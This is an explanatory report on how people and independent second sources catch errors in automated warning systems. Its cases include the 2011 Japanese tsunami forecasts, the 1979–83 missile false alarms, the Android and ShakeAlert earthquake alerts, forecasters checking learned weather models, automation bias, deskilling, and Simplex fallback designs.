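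The low forecast stood for about 25 minutes, and in Iwate even the second forecast was too low. Around 20,000 people died or went missing. No one knows how many of them would have survived with a better first forecast, but the agency thinks the low figures may have led some people to trust the seawalls and delay leaving. Its early reports of small waves, such as one of 0.2 m, may have had the same effect. A later correction does not always reach people, because the earthquake may have cut off their electricity.

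Since March 2013, when the first magnitude estimate for a very large earthquake might be too low, the agency has assumed the largest earthquake expected in that area and described the coming tsunami as "Huge" instead of giving a height. To recognise such cases, it checks the first estimate against other signs, such as the size of the area with strong shaking. One of the new methods would have estimated a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds in 2011, in time for the first warning. The new rule will sometimes produce a warning that is too strong, which the agency prefers to one that is too weak.

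### Two kinds of missile sensor

The US missile warning system was designed from early on to use two physically different sources of data. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater call this "dual phenomenology".

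Infrared satellites and radars are useful together because they give false alarms for different reasons. Some natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground look like a rocket motor in infrared light, but a radar should detect no missile there. In October 1979, a radar on the west coast falsely reported a missile launch when it detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Satellites should detect no burning motor in a case like that.

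According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack and the older northern radars about 15. A commander who waited for the radars as well would therefore lose 10 to 15 minutes. Requiring both sensors reduces false alarms but increases the risk of acting too late, as does issuing a storm warning only when two models both predict the storm.

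The American system required stronger evidence for more serious responses. In 1980 the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, would order crews to start their engines on a single indication of attack, because they could easily shut them down again. A possible threat to North America led to a conference of senior officers. The president would become involved only if the threat persisted, and no conference had ever reached that stage.

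### The false attacks of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) falsely showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning computers during testing, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors. NORAD never found out exactly how the data got there. After four months of tests, its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the failure could not be reproduced and might have been human error, computer error or both.

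*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation that officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed signs inconsistent with a real attack within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally but detected no missiles. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false. Even so, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

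Six minutes may have been barely fast enough. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, former CIA director Robert Gates recalls a story told by Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser at the time. In Brzezinski's account, he was one minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The president would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The story is second-hand, but it does not conflict with Brown's timing.

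Two kinds of sensor might not have been enough here, because a simulated attack can include both false satellite detections and false radar tracks. But the satellites and the newer radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as to NORAD's computers, so officers elsewhere could compare NORAD's picture with the measurements. The other radars reported only to NORAD. Without the direct lines, every command post would have seen the same false attack and had nothing to compare it to.

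The same comparison exposed a different fault in June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages formatted like real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. The Strategic Air Command's displays showed 2 missiles, then more 18 seconds later, and it sent its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because they had no display of what their system was sending. Officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving warnings of different attacks.

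After the incident, NORAD changed its software to recognise the error if it recurred. The error happened again three days later, but the software did not immediately identify it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The bomber crews started their engines again, and people again had to work out that the attack was false.

The 1979 incident considerably reassured Brown that human judgement could override computer mistakes. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, was less reassured because the officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been in crisis. His objection is a good one, because during a real Soviet test the sensors that the officers used to dismiss the false missiles would have detected real ones. The incidents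 are better evidence for giving people a separate set of measurements than for relying on their judgement alone.

The officers had been good at recognising false data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater doubted whether the officers would have coped with a real attack that began during the confusion.

### Sunlight mistaken for rockets

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new and less reliable satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

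Sunlight probably caused the false alarm, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite, an American missile field and the sun were almost exactly in line, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The Soviet designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep out natural background light, but near the equinox this angle allowed the reflection.

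Petrov had weaker evidence than the Americans. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They then looked at the satellite's visual picture and saw no launch, but the picture came from the same spacecraft as the alarm, so it tested the computer's interpretation and only partly tested the sensor. Soviet radars could have provided independent evidence only once the supposed missiles rose above the horizon, with perhaps 15 minutes left.

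Petrov's other reasons for doubting the alarm came from general knowledge. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, an attack with only five missiles seemed absurd, and the system was known to give false alarms. An officer might have found a more reliable system harder to disbelieve, because people tend to accept the output of a machine that is usually right. The operators' distrust of their equipment therefore helped protect against acting on a false alarm, though it could also have made them slow to recognise a real attack.

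Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the popular accounts that often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. The alarm went automatically to higher command centres, apparently including the General Staff, so Petrov could not have stopped it. The officers there would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they had believed it, Soviet procedure would have been to prepare the forces and then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. On this account, the best safeguard was the plan to wait, because it meant nobody had to decide within minutes whether to trust the warning system.

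The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight could not reflect off the clouds into both satellites at once. The second satellite also used an infrared sensor, so it protected against this error better than against faults common to all infrared sensors.

### Earthquake alerts with seconds to spare

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses the motion sensors in phones to detect shaking and warn people farther away. It is meant partly for countries without the seismometer networks that other warning systems need. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years.

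On 6 February 2023 an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 struck southern Türkiye. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, Google's Android alert system estimated a magnitude of 4.5 after 7.1 seconds and never went above 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9. About half a million phones within 64 km received the less urgent of the system's two alerts. More than 10 million people were within 158 km of the epicentre, but only 469 users received the more urgent "Take Action" alert, as Eastern Eye's *Millions missed life-saving alerts during deadly Turkey quake* reports. For a second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, the estimate reached 6.3. More than 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes.

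Google blamed "limitations to the detection algorithms", according to Android Authority. It is unclear from this whether any of those algorithms were trained with machine learning. No second source or person corrected the estimate in time.

The system did much better in April 2025, when an earthquake of magnitude 6.2 struck near Istanbul. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. The median warning time for weak shaking was 56 seconds. This is good evidence that the system works for strong but not exceptional earthquakes, but weaker evidence that it works for the largest ones, which it handled poorly in 2023.

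ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that the US Geological Survey runs for the western United States, issued a false alarm at 8:06 on the morning of 4 December 2025. It reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when none had occurred, and people as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts telling them to take cover. A geophysicist at the survey told Reuters that it was probably the first time the agency had reported an entirely imaginary earthquake.

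The system had relied on five seismometers. USGS (2026) found that three of them gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had broken down, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient.

Three of the five stations shared a faulty link, so their signals were not independent. Suppose that each station, and the link, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing false signals in a given minute. Five independent errors would coincide once in 10¹⁵ minutes. With the shared link, a false alarm from all five stations takes only three faults, one in the link and one in each of the other two stations. Those would coincide about once in 10⁹ minutes, or a million times as often.

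Accounts differ on how long the error lasted. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada were a false alarm*, writes that the agency cancelled the alert several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* says it took about an hour. Either way, anyone who followed the instruction had already taken cover. The false alarm did little direct harm, but members of Congress complained in a letter that it had confused emergency managers as well as the public (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025).

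### Time, independence and authority

| Case | Time in which a correction was useful | Second source | What corrected the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, 2011–13 | Weeks | CDC figures, about two weeks later | Outside comparison, after more than a year |
| Japanese tsunami, 2011 | Minutes to an hour | Buoy and coastal gauges | Agency staff, after 28 and 44 minutes |
| US missile warning, 1979 | Minutes | Satellites and radars on direct lines | Duty officers, in under 6 minutes |
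| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Minutes | Picture from the same satellite, radars later | Duty officer's report to the next level |
| Android alerts, 2023 | Seconds | None in use | Nothing in time |
| ShakeAlert, 2025 | Seconds | None beyond the network itself | The agency, minutes to an hour later |

People corrected errors when they had minutes to respond and a separate measurement to check against. The error lasted longest in the flu case, even though people there had the most time and an independent second source. Having both is therefore not enough if nobody is required to act when the sources disagree.

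Earthquake alerts leave little time for human review because the most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km per second. When Google's system made its first estimate, after 7.1 seconds, the waves had covered about 25 km. They would have reached people 158 km away after about 45 seconds, so even a perfect alert could have given those people at most 38 seconds of warning. If a seismologist had checked the estimate for just ten seconds before releasing it, the waves would have reached 60 km, and almost everyone in the area where phones received an alert would have lost their warning. The American officers in 1979 took up to a minute to notice the first anomalies in data already in front of them, and earthquake waves travel about 210 km in that time.

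People who have longer to check a warning also have more data to check it against. The Japanese agency had a measurement of the wave itself after half an hour. Someone checking an earthquake warning after a few seconds has only the same few readings as the computer. The earthquake may not have reached its final size by then, because a large fault can take more than a minute to finish breaking.

For warnings this fast, people have to decide beforehand how many stations must agree, make sure those stations do not share a link, and choose what to assume when a measurement is near the limit of its method. The Japanese rule for very large earthquakes works this way, so staff no longer have to recognise during the event that the first magnitude may be far too low. After the alert, people can still cancel it or send a stronger one.

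Most weather warnings leave more time. The forecaster in the campsite example could wait three hours for the radar, but a flash flood that develops within half an hour leaves much less time to wait.

The authority to override also differed between cases. Outside researchers could criticise Google's flu estimates but not change them, and Petrov could give an opinion but not hold back the alarm. The Japanese agency could change its warning as soon as it had better data, so it issued a new forecast only four minutes after the buoy's signal. But without a procedure for using its sea-bed gauges, it could not use them quickly. A service therefore needs to decide in advance who may change a warning and what evidence they may use.

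### The errors and successes that nobody writes up

A weather service cannot use these cases to estimate how often a second source works, because investigators mostly write reports about dramatic failures and narrow escapes. They rarely report a false signal that an operator quickly dismissed, and they cannot report an error that nobody noticed.

The American missile records give some idea of how many quiet successes go undescribed. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor signals or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four incidents in 1979 and 1980 led to the next level of conference. Hart and Goldwater describe those four and give only totals for the rest, which include nearly all the quiet successes.

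Unnoticed or unpublished errors make warning systems look more reliable than they are. Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary, with almost no documents on accidents. The public didn't know about a false alert on 28 May 1980 until decades later, when the National Security Archive published a memo that mentioned it. In 2023 Google told the BBC that its earthquake alerts in Türkiye had "performed well", according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Google took more than two years to admit that the alerts had failed, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*.

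Public inquiries alone may not show how often a human check works. If a check stopped 98 of every 100 serious errors within minutes and the other two led to inquiries, a reader of those inquiries would find two failures and no successes. The inquiries might look much the same if the check stopped only half the errors and nobody noticed most of the others. To tell the two situations apart, a service has to record every disagreement and every false signal, including those that caused no harm. NORAD's staff thought equipment errors sent out false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of them before June 1980.

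## Whether human experts can catch a model's errors

Weather services have better records of human corrections than the missile commands had. Many keep both the model's forecast and the one the forecaster issued, so anyone can score the two against the weather that followed. These scores measure what forecasters add on average, but are less informative about the rare days when a model fails badly. The best evidence about those days comes from experiments on attention and from other professions that work alongside machines.

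### Forecasters against the best automatic forecast

One of the longest comparisons comes from the Weather Prediction Center, which issues national rain and temperature forecasts for the United States. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), scored its rain forecasts with

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

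Over two decades, human forecasters' scores for predicting where at least 25 mm of rain would fall the next day were 20–40% better than those of the two main American physical models. From 2008 to 2012, their scores were 5–15% better than those of ECMWF's physical model.

The forecasters kept their lead while the models improved. The US global model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At its long-term rate of progress, it would have needed about 13 more years to match the forecasters' 2012 score. A similar calculation for 2001 gave 14 years, so the lag had barely shrunk in over a decade. The forecasters were using the same models, and their scores rose along with the models' scores.

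Part of this lead comes from information rather than judgement. The forecasters worked three to seven hours after the model output arrived, so they had newer observations, and they could compare several models. Novak and colleagues therefore also compared them with a program that combined many physical forecasts, corrected for past errors and adjusted the rain for mountains. Its forecast was ready an hour before theirs. In 2012 the two did not differ significantly, even for extreme rain of 76 mm or more in a day. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, the corrected average of ECMWF's ensemble was significantly better than the forecasters.

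*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* had found a similar result at 29 American locations in the early 2000s. A simple average of several statistically corrected forecasts roughly matched or beat the local forecasters at nearly every location. The forecasters did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal.

A failsafe depends more on large corrections than on small ones. When the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters changed an automatic temperature forecast by at least 4.4 °C, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. Small changes reduced the error by about 5%. This is good evidence that forecasters can recognise when one model is badly wrong. But the automatic forecast came from a single model, and the forecasters could also see other models' predictions. If they made most of the large corrections because a second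 model's forecast was different, a service that kept its forecasters but dropped the second model would lose much of the benefit.

Novak told Herbst (2022) that forecasters often improve on the automatic guidance in bigger events. For extreme rain, forecasters did better than raw models one day ahead. Three days ahead, they had lost most of that advantage, and in some years they did worse than a single raw model.

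All these results predate machine-learning forecast models, which are harder for human forecasters to improve on. In the 2025 hurricane season, for instance, the position errors of Google DeepMind's model for Atlantic storms were nearly a fifth smaller than the official forecast's three days ahead, though slightly larger five days ahead.

### Two flood studies with opposite patterns

River forecasters have had a more favourable test. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares learned models with the forecasts that the California Nevada River Forecast Center issued at the time. Forecasters there run a physical river model and correct its errors by hand. The comparison covers 50 sites from 2012 to 2022, with forecasts from 1 to 96 hours ahead.

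According to Eos, the forecasters generally predicted flows and flood peaks better than the learned models, especially at longer lead times. *The value of forecasters-in-the-loop in real-time flood forecasting* explains that the forecasters were at a disadvantage because they had only rain forecasts, while the models received data on the rain that actually fell. The paper's summary puts the forecasters ahead at every lead time, but Eos reports that the models could do better in the first hours.

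McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*. An expert with a physical model was more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and their learned model was significantly better after that. Both had the same imperfect rain forecast. The learned model also re-estimates the catchment's condition, such as soil wetness, from the latest measurements.

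The two studies used different networks and different forecasting offices, so both results can be right. But together they don't give a service a general rule for when it needs a human forecaster.

Both studies compared a forecaster who had a physical model with a learned model that had no forecaster. The physical model could account for some or all of the difference, so the forecaster's contribution remains unknown. Researchers would have to score each model with and without a forecaster to separate the two effects. Neither study tested a forecaster reviewing a learned flood forecast, which is the combination that more and more services will use.

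### Watching a machine that is usually right

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, produces two kinds of error. People miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or they follow the machine's wrong instruction despite having better evidence.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had reliable gauges, and half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce a problem, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it in about two thirds of cases.

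A related problem is complacency, or failing to keep watching the system. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. Volunteers caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when it alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. Volunteers who had nothing else to do caught nearly all of them. Apparently people can monitor a machine well, but stop when it seems dependable and they have other work to do.

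Neither set of percentages should be applied to forecasters, who have years of training and hours rather than seconds to respond. The mechanism is more likely to apply to them. For a forecaster on a busy shift, a learned model that has given good forecasts every day for two years resembles the constant system in the second experiment.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is hard to design automated systems whose failures people can reliably catch. Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, but operators have had little chance to practise. And if engineers chose the computer because it makes better decisions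 than a person, the person has no obvious way to check its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her argument applies only partly to forecasting, because a forecaster can compare a network's output with the sky, the radar and another model, even though nobody can check the network's arithmetic.

Statistics also help explain why forecasters stop objecting as models improve. Suppose a forecaster doubts 80% of seriously wrong forecasts but also a small share of good ones. The invented figures below show how often those doubts would be justified.

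| Seriously wrong forecasts | Good forecasts that the forecaster doubts | Share of doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 5% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 45% |

In the first row, five of a thousand forecasts are bad. The forecaster doubts four of them, along with about 50 good ones. If the model becomes five times as reliable and the forecaster's judgement stays the same, about 98% of the forecaster's objections are wrong, so deferring to the model becomes a reasonable response to experience. Better evidence, as in the last row, helps far more than a general instruction to be sceptical. Even then, more than half the doubts are mistaken, so a doubt should normally lead to another check before anyone changes the forecast.

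Forecasters can also reject a model that is right. Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans* (2024) recounts that the learned model GraphCast showed where Hurricane Lee would make landfall three days before the traditional models did. A forecaster who trusted only the traditional models would have had three fewer days of warning.

### Snellman's "meteorological cancer"

Weather forecasters were debating this before Bainbridge wrote. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, Snellman (1977) complained that a forecaster at the US National Weather Service could come to work, accept the computer's forecast, put it into words and go home. Snellman, who ran the scientific services division for the western states, called this habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. He asked whether forecasters who only passed on guidance could be expected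 to perform in a crisis, and compared them to athletes who play in important games without practising.

Snellman blamed the incentives. Managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right.

As a remedy, the headquarters of Snellman's region began scoring each office's rain probabilities against the automated guidance in December 1975. Every week it sent out the results, ranking the offices by how much they had improved on the guidance. That winter, the region's forecasters issued their best public rain probabilities so far, and they improved on the guidance for the later forecast periods by a record amount. One winter without a comparison group is modest evidence, and Snellman was openly defending the forecaster's role. But the programme was cheap, and a service could repeat it with guidance from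 machine-learning models.

The same programme showed that an average score can hide differences in skill at predicting dangerous weather. At 16 airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet, while the automatic system predicted 11%, yet the two were about equal on the Weather Service's standard score. Snellman thought the forecasters were clearly better for aviation, although hit rates don't account for false alarms.

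*Combining Human and Computer Generated Forecasts* looks back on Snellman's warning and notes that forecasts kept getting more accurate, though the model guidance became harder to improve on. This only partly answers the warning, because better models would make the final forecast more accurate even if forecasters contributed less each year. The Weather Prediction Center's steady lead over raw models is stronger evidence that its forecasters did not stop thinking.

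Canada's Prairie and Arctic Storm Prediction Centre went further and fully automated its extended forecasts in 2001, mainly because of workload, according to Purcell. Complaints increased, especially from meteorologists who were convinced they could do better. The Winnipeg office also began to score its public forecasts in detail that year, and the official forecasts improved considerably, which Purcell credits to the scores and a revival of short-term forecasting techniques. As in Snellman's region, forecasters seem to have done better once they could see their results.

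### Doctors who work with AI on some days

Forecasters who rely on learned models for years may lose the ability to forecast without them. The best-known recent evidence on such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in the bowel. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used the AI or not depending on the date of the examination. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which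 they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The most serious objection is that a heavier workload may have hurried the doctors, which would lead them to find fewer adenomas whether or not AI had affected their skill. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection on the days with AI was 25.3%, also below the rate before AI was introduced. That would be surprising if the AI helped as much as earlier trials suggest and nothing else had changed, although Budzyń and colleagues think deskilling may have made the AI look better in those trials than it was.

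Other critics pointed out that the patients seen before and after AI was introduced were different. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. A clinical AI specialist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues did adjust for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained.

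A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

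| Doctors | Before AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4%, on days between AI days |
| Pedersen: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Pedersen: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is real but temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is gone. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a Japanese study of 53 doctors over three years, in which the better doctors kept improving at examinations without AI and the others did not change. Ordinary experience gained over those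 three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

On this evidence, deskilling within months is possible but not established. Forecasting also differs from colonoscopy, where a doctor has to spot something on a moving picture within seconds. Forecasters have worked with computer guidance since the 1960s, so few have unaided skill to lose. They could instead lose the ability to recognise a model's typical mistakes, though they already have to relearn part of that whenever a new version arrives.

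If the Polish result is right, however, it is a reason for caution about human fallbacks. Forecasters whose service sometimes loses its learned model would be like staff at the Polish centres on days without AI, suddenly working without help they had come to expect.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues compare their doctors with airline pilots. They cite a 2016 paper by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, in which 126 airline pilots flew a simulated landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, are therefore at a disadvantage however many hours they have flown.

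In a smaller experiment that is closer to forecasting, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, gradually taking the automation away. Most could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who had stayed mentally involved while the automation was flying seemed to retain more of these skills.

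A forecaster's job consists almost entirely of such mental tasks. The result suggests that reading the model's output every day is not enough practice, and that forecasters need to keep working out for themselves what the atmosphere is doing. However, a study of 16 pilots is too small to establish this.

### What forecasters think of learned guidance

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* reports interviews with 29 American forecasters, who were tentatively open to using machine-learning models. Several worried that the technology could replace them or remove them from the process. At a NOAA forecasting exercise in 2021, participants judged machine-learning products much as they judged other guidance.

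*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* reports interviews with 16 forecasters about prototype AI products and finds that trust developed over time. Experience can correct both too much trust and too little, but only for the kinds of weather that occur during a trial, so two quiet years would teach forecasters very little about how a learned model handles a record flood.

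The UK Met Office has publicly committed to keeping people in the process. *Beyond the forecast* (Ramsdale, 2026) explains why the Met Office's operational meteorology fellow thinks human expertise still matters. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* says that expert meteorologists will continue to refine forecast details and that staff are taking data science courses. The Met Office also expects meteorologists to remain part of the warnings process and to use their knowledge "where it counts".

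### The case for taking forecasters off routine work

Cliff Mass, a meteorologist at the University of Washington, argues that the National Weather Service's forecasting process is outdated and leaves its staff no time for tasks that would help the public more (Mass, 2018). The scores support much of this argument. If a corrected ensemble does as well as a forecaster on most days, the hours forecasters spend adjusting tomorrow's temperature by half a degree are largely wasted.

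Accuracy is also only one part of a forecaster's job. Novak and colleagues distinguish the quality of a forecast, meaning how well it matches the weather, from its value to the people who use it. A forecaster can tell a mayor which underpass floods first, or explain to a school what a 30% chance of ice means for the morning buses. Threat scores don't measure this kind of help. ECMWF's *Comparison of deterministic forecasts generated by computer models and manual methods* adds that forecasters deliberately leave out details nobody can predict. An ensemble average now removes many of these details automatically, but it doesn't explain the forecast to the people who use it.

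Ramsdale's *Towards a Future Forecast Process* proposes training a machine learning program on past severe weather warnings to flag possible hazards, so that meteorologists can concentrate on those. This would use their time well if the program found every hazard. But if the AI forecast misses a hazard, the program may miss it too, and meteorologists would have no prompt to look for it. It would be safer if the program also used the physical model's forecast.

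Snellman's comparison to an athlete is the main argument against giving up routine forecasts altogether, since ordinary days are when forecasters learn how the models behave. But forecasters can stop editing every number that goes to the public and still practise diagnosing the weather.

### What a forecaster needs in order to overrule a model

A forecaster who approves every warning may still be unable to stop a bad one. In that case, the approval meets a procedural requirement, and perhaps a legal one, but does not protect anyone from the error.

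Time is the easiest requirement to calculate. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe a rule from power grids:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action takes

Suppose a river will flood a campsite at 22:00 and clearing the site takes three hours, so the decision to evacuate is due by 19:00. If the forecast arrives at 18:15, the forecaster has 45 minutes to check it. A forecaster covering four threatened valleys has about 11 minutes for each. Learned models leave more time for checking because their forecasts arrive sooner, provided managers don't use the time saved to give each forecaster more valleys.

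Staffing affects how much forecasters can check. According to news reports at the time, the US National Weather Service lost between 500 and 600 employees in the first half of 2025 through dismissals, buyouts and early retirement, and some local offices could no longer staff every night shift. In August 2025 it received permission to hire about 450 people. Headcounts do not measure how many model errors went unnoticed, but an office with nobody on duty overnight has to rely on a neighbouring office to catch errors during those hours.

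The forecaster also needs information that the suspect forecast did not shape. Radar, river gauges and physical model runs provide this to different degrees, but an explanation generated from the learned model's own output does not. The order in which forecasters see information may matter too. If they study the observations and write down what they expect before opening the model's forecast, they have something to compare it with. Budzyń and colleagues mention similar "cognitive forcing" techniques as a possible remedy in medicine, though they did not test them.

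Forecasters who have the authority to overrule a model must also be allowed to make mistakes. In the invented example above, even a forecaster with good evidence was wrong more than half the times they doubted the model. If managers reprimand forecasters for each mistaken change, their staff will soon stop objecting. A fairer method is to record the evidence for every change, score all the changes together, and compare the result with the forecasts the model would have issued. The service would then also learn which kinds of change to discourage.

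Regular practice is the requirement services are most likely to neglect, because it brings no visible benefit on an ordinary day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter on the Polish study, recommends scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. A weather service can do this without giving the public a worse forecast if one forecaster prepares a second version without AI, which the service does not issue.

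Trainers could also use past failures for practice, by mixing old forecasts that went badly wrong with a larger number of good ones, removing the dates, and asking forecasters which they would question. This would directly measure the two figures in the table, how many bad forecasts people doubt and how many good ones. The sample would have to be fairly large because, by the rule of three, a forecaster who caught all of 30 planted errors could still be missing one in ten. Forecasters would probably also do worse on a busy night shift than in a training room where they expect planted errors.

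## How a fallback is designed, tested and required by rules

Forecasters who doubt a model need another forecast and a rule for when to use it. Control engineers face a similar problem when they want to fly an aircraft with software that is too complex to prove correct. One standard solution is the Simplex design, in which a high-performing component normally controls the system, a simpler, trusted one serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between them.

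### Switching while the backup can still help

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is very fast but cannot be verified, and the other is slow but has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A short program checks that the list is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program may take. If the list is out of order or time runs out, the slow program sorts it, so the result is always right. Crenshaw (2008), one of Sha's doctoral students, describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

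A moving machine is harder to check, because an accident can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed yet, but no brakes can save it. The monitor has to switch earlier, while the backup can still stop the car. For a car driving straight at a wall, it should apply the brakes when

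distance to the wall − v²/(2a) < margin

Here v is the speed, a is the strongest possible braking, and v²/(2a) is the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to choose the margin, based on how much the situation can change before the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between checks. With a margin of 3 m, which also allows for some acceleration, the brakes come on 28 m from the wall.

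If the car starts far enough from the wall, this rule guarantees that the car never hits it, whatever the main controller does. The guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the stopping distance. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the monitor and the backup must also run correctly in every cycle.

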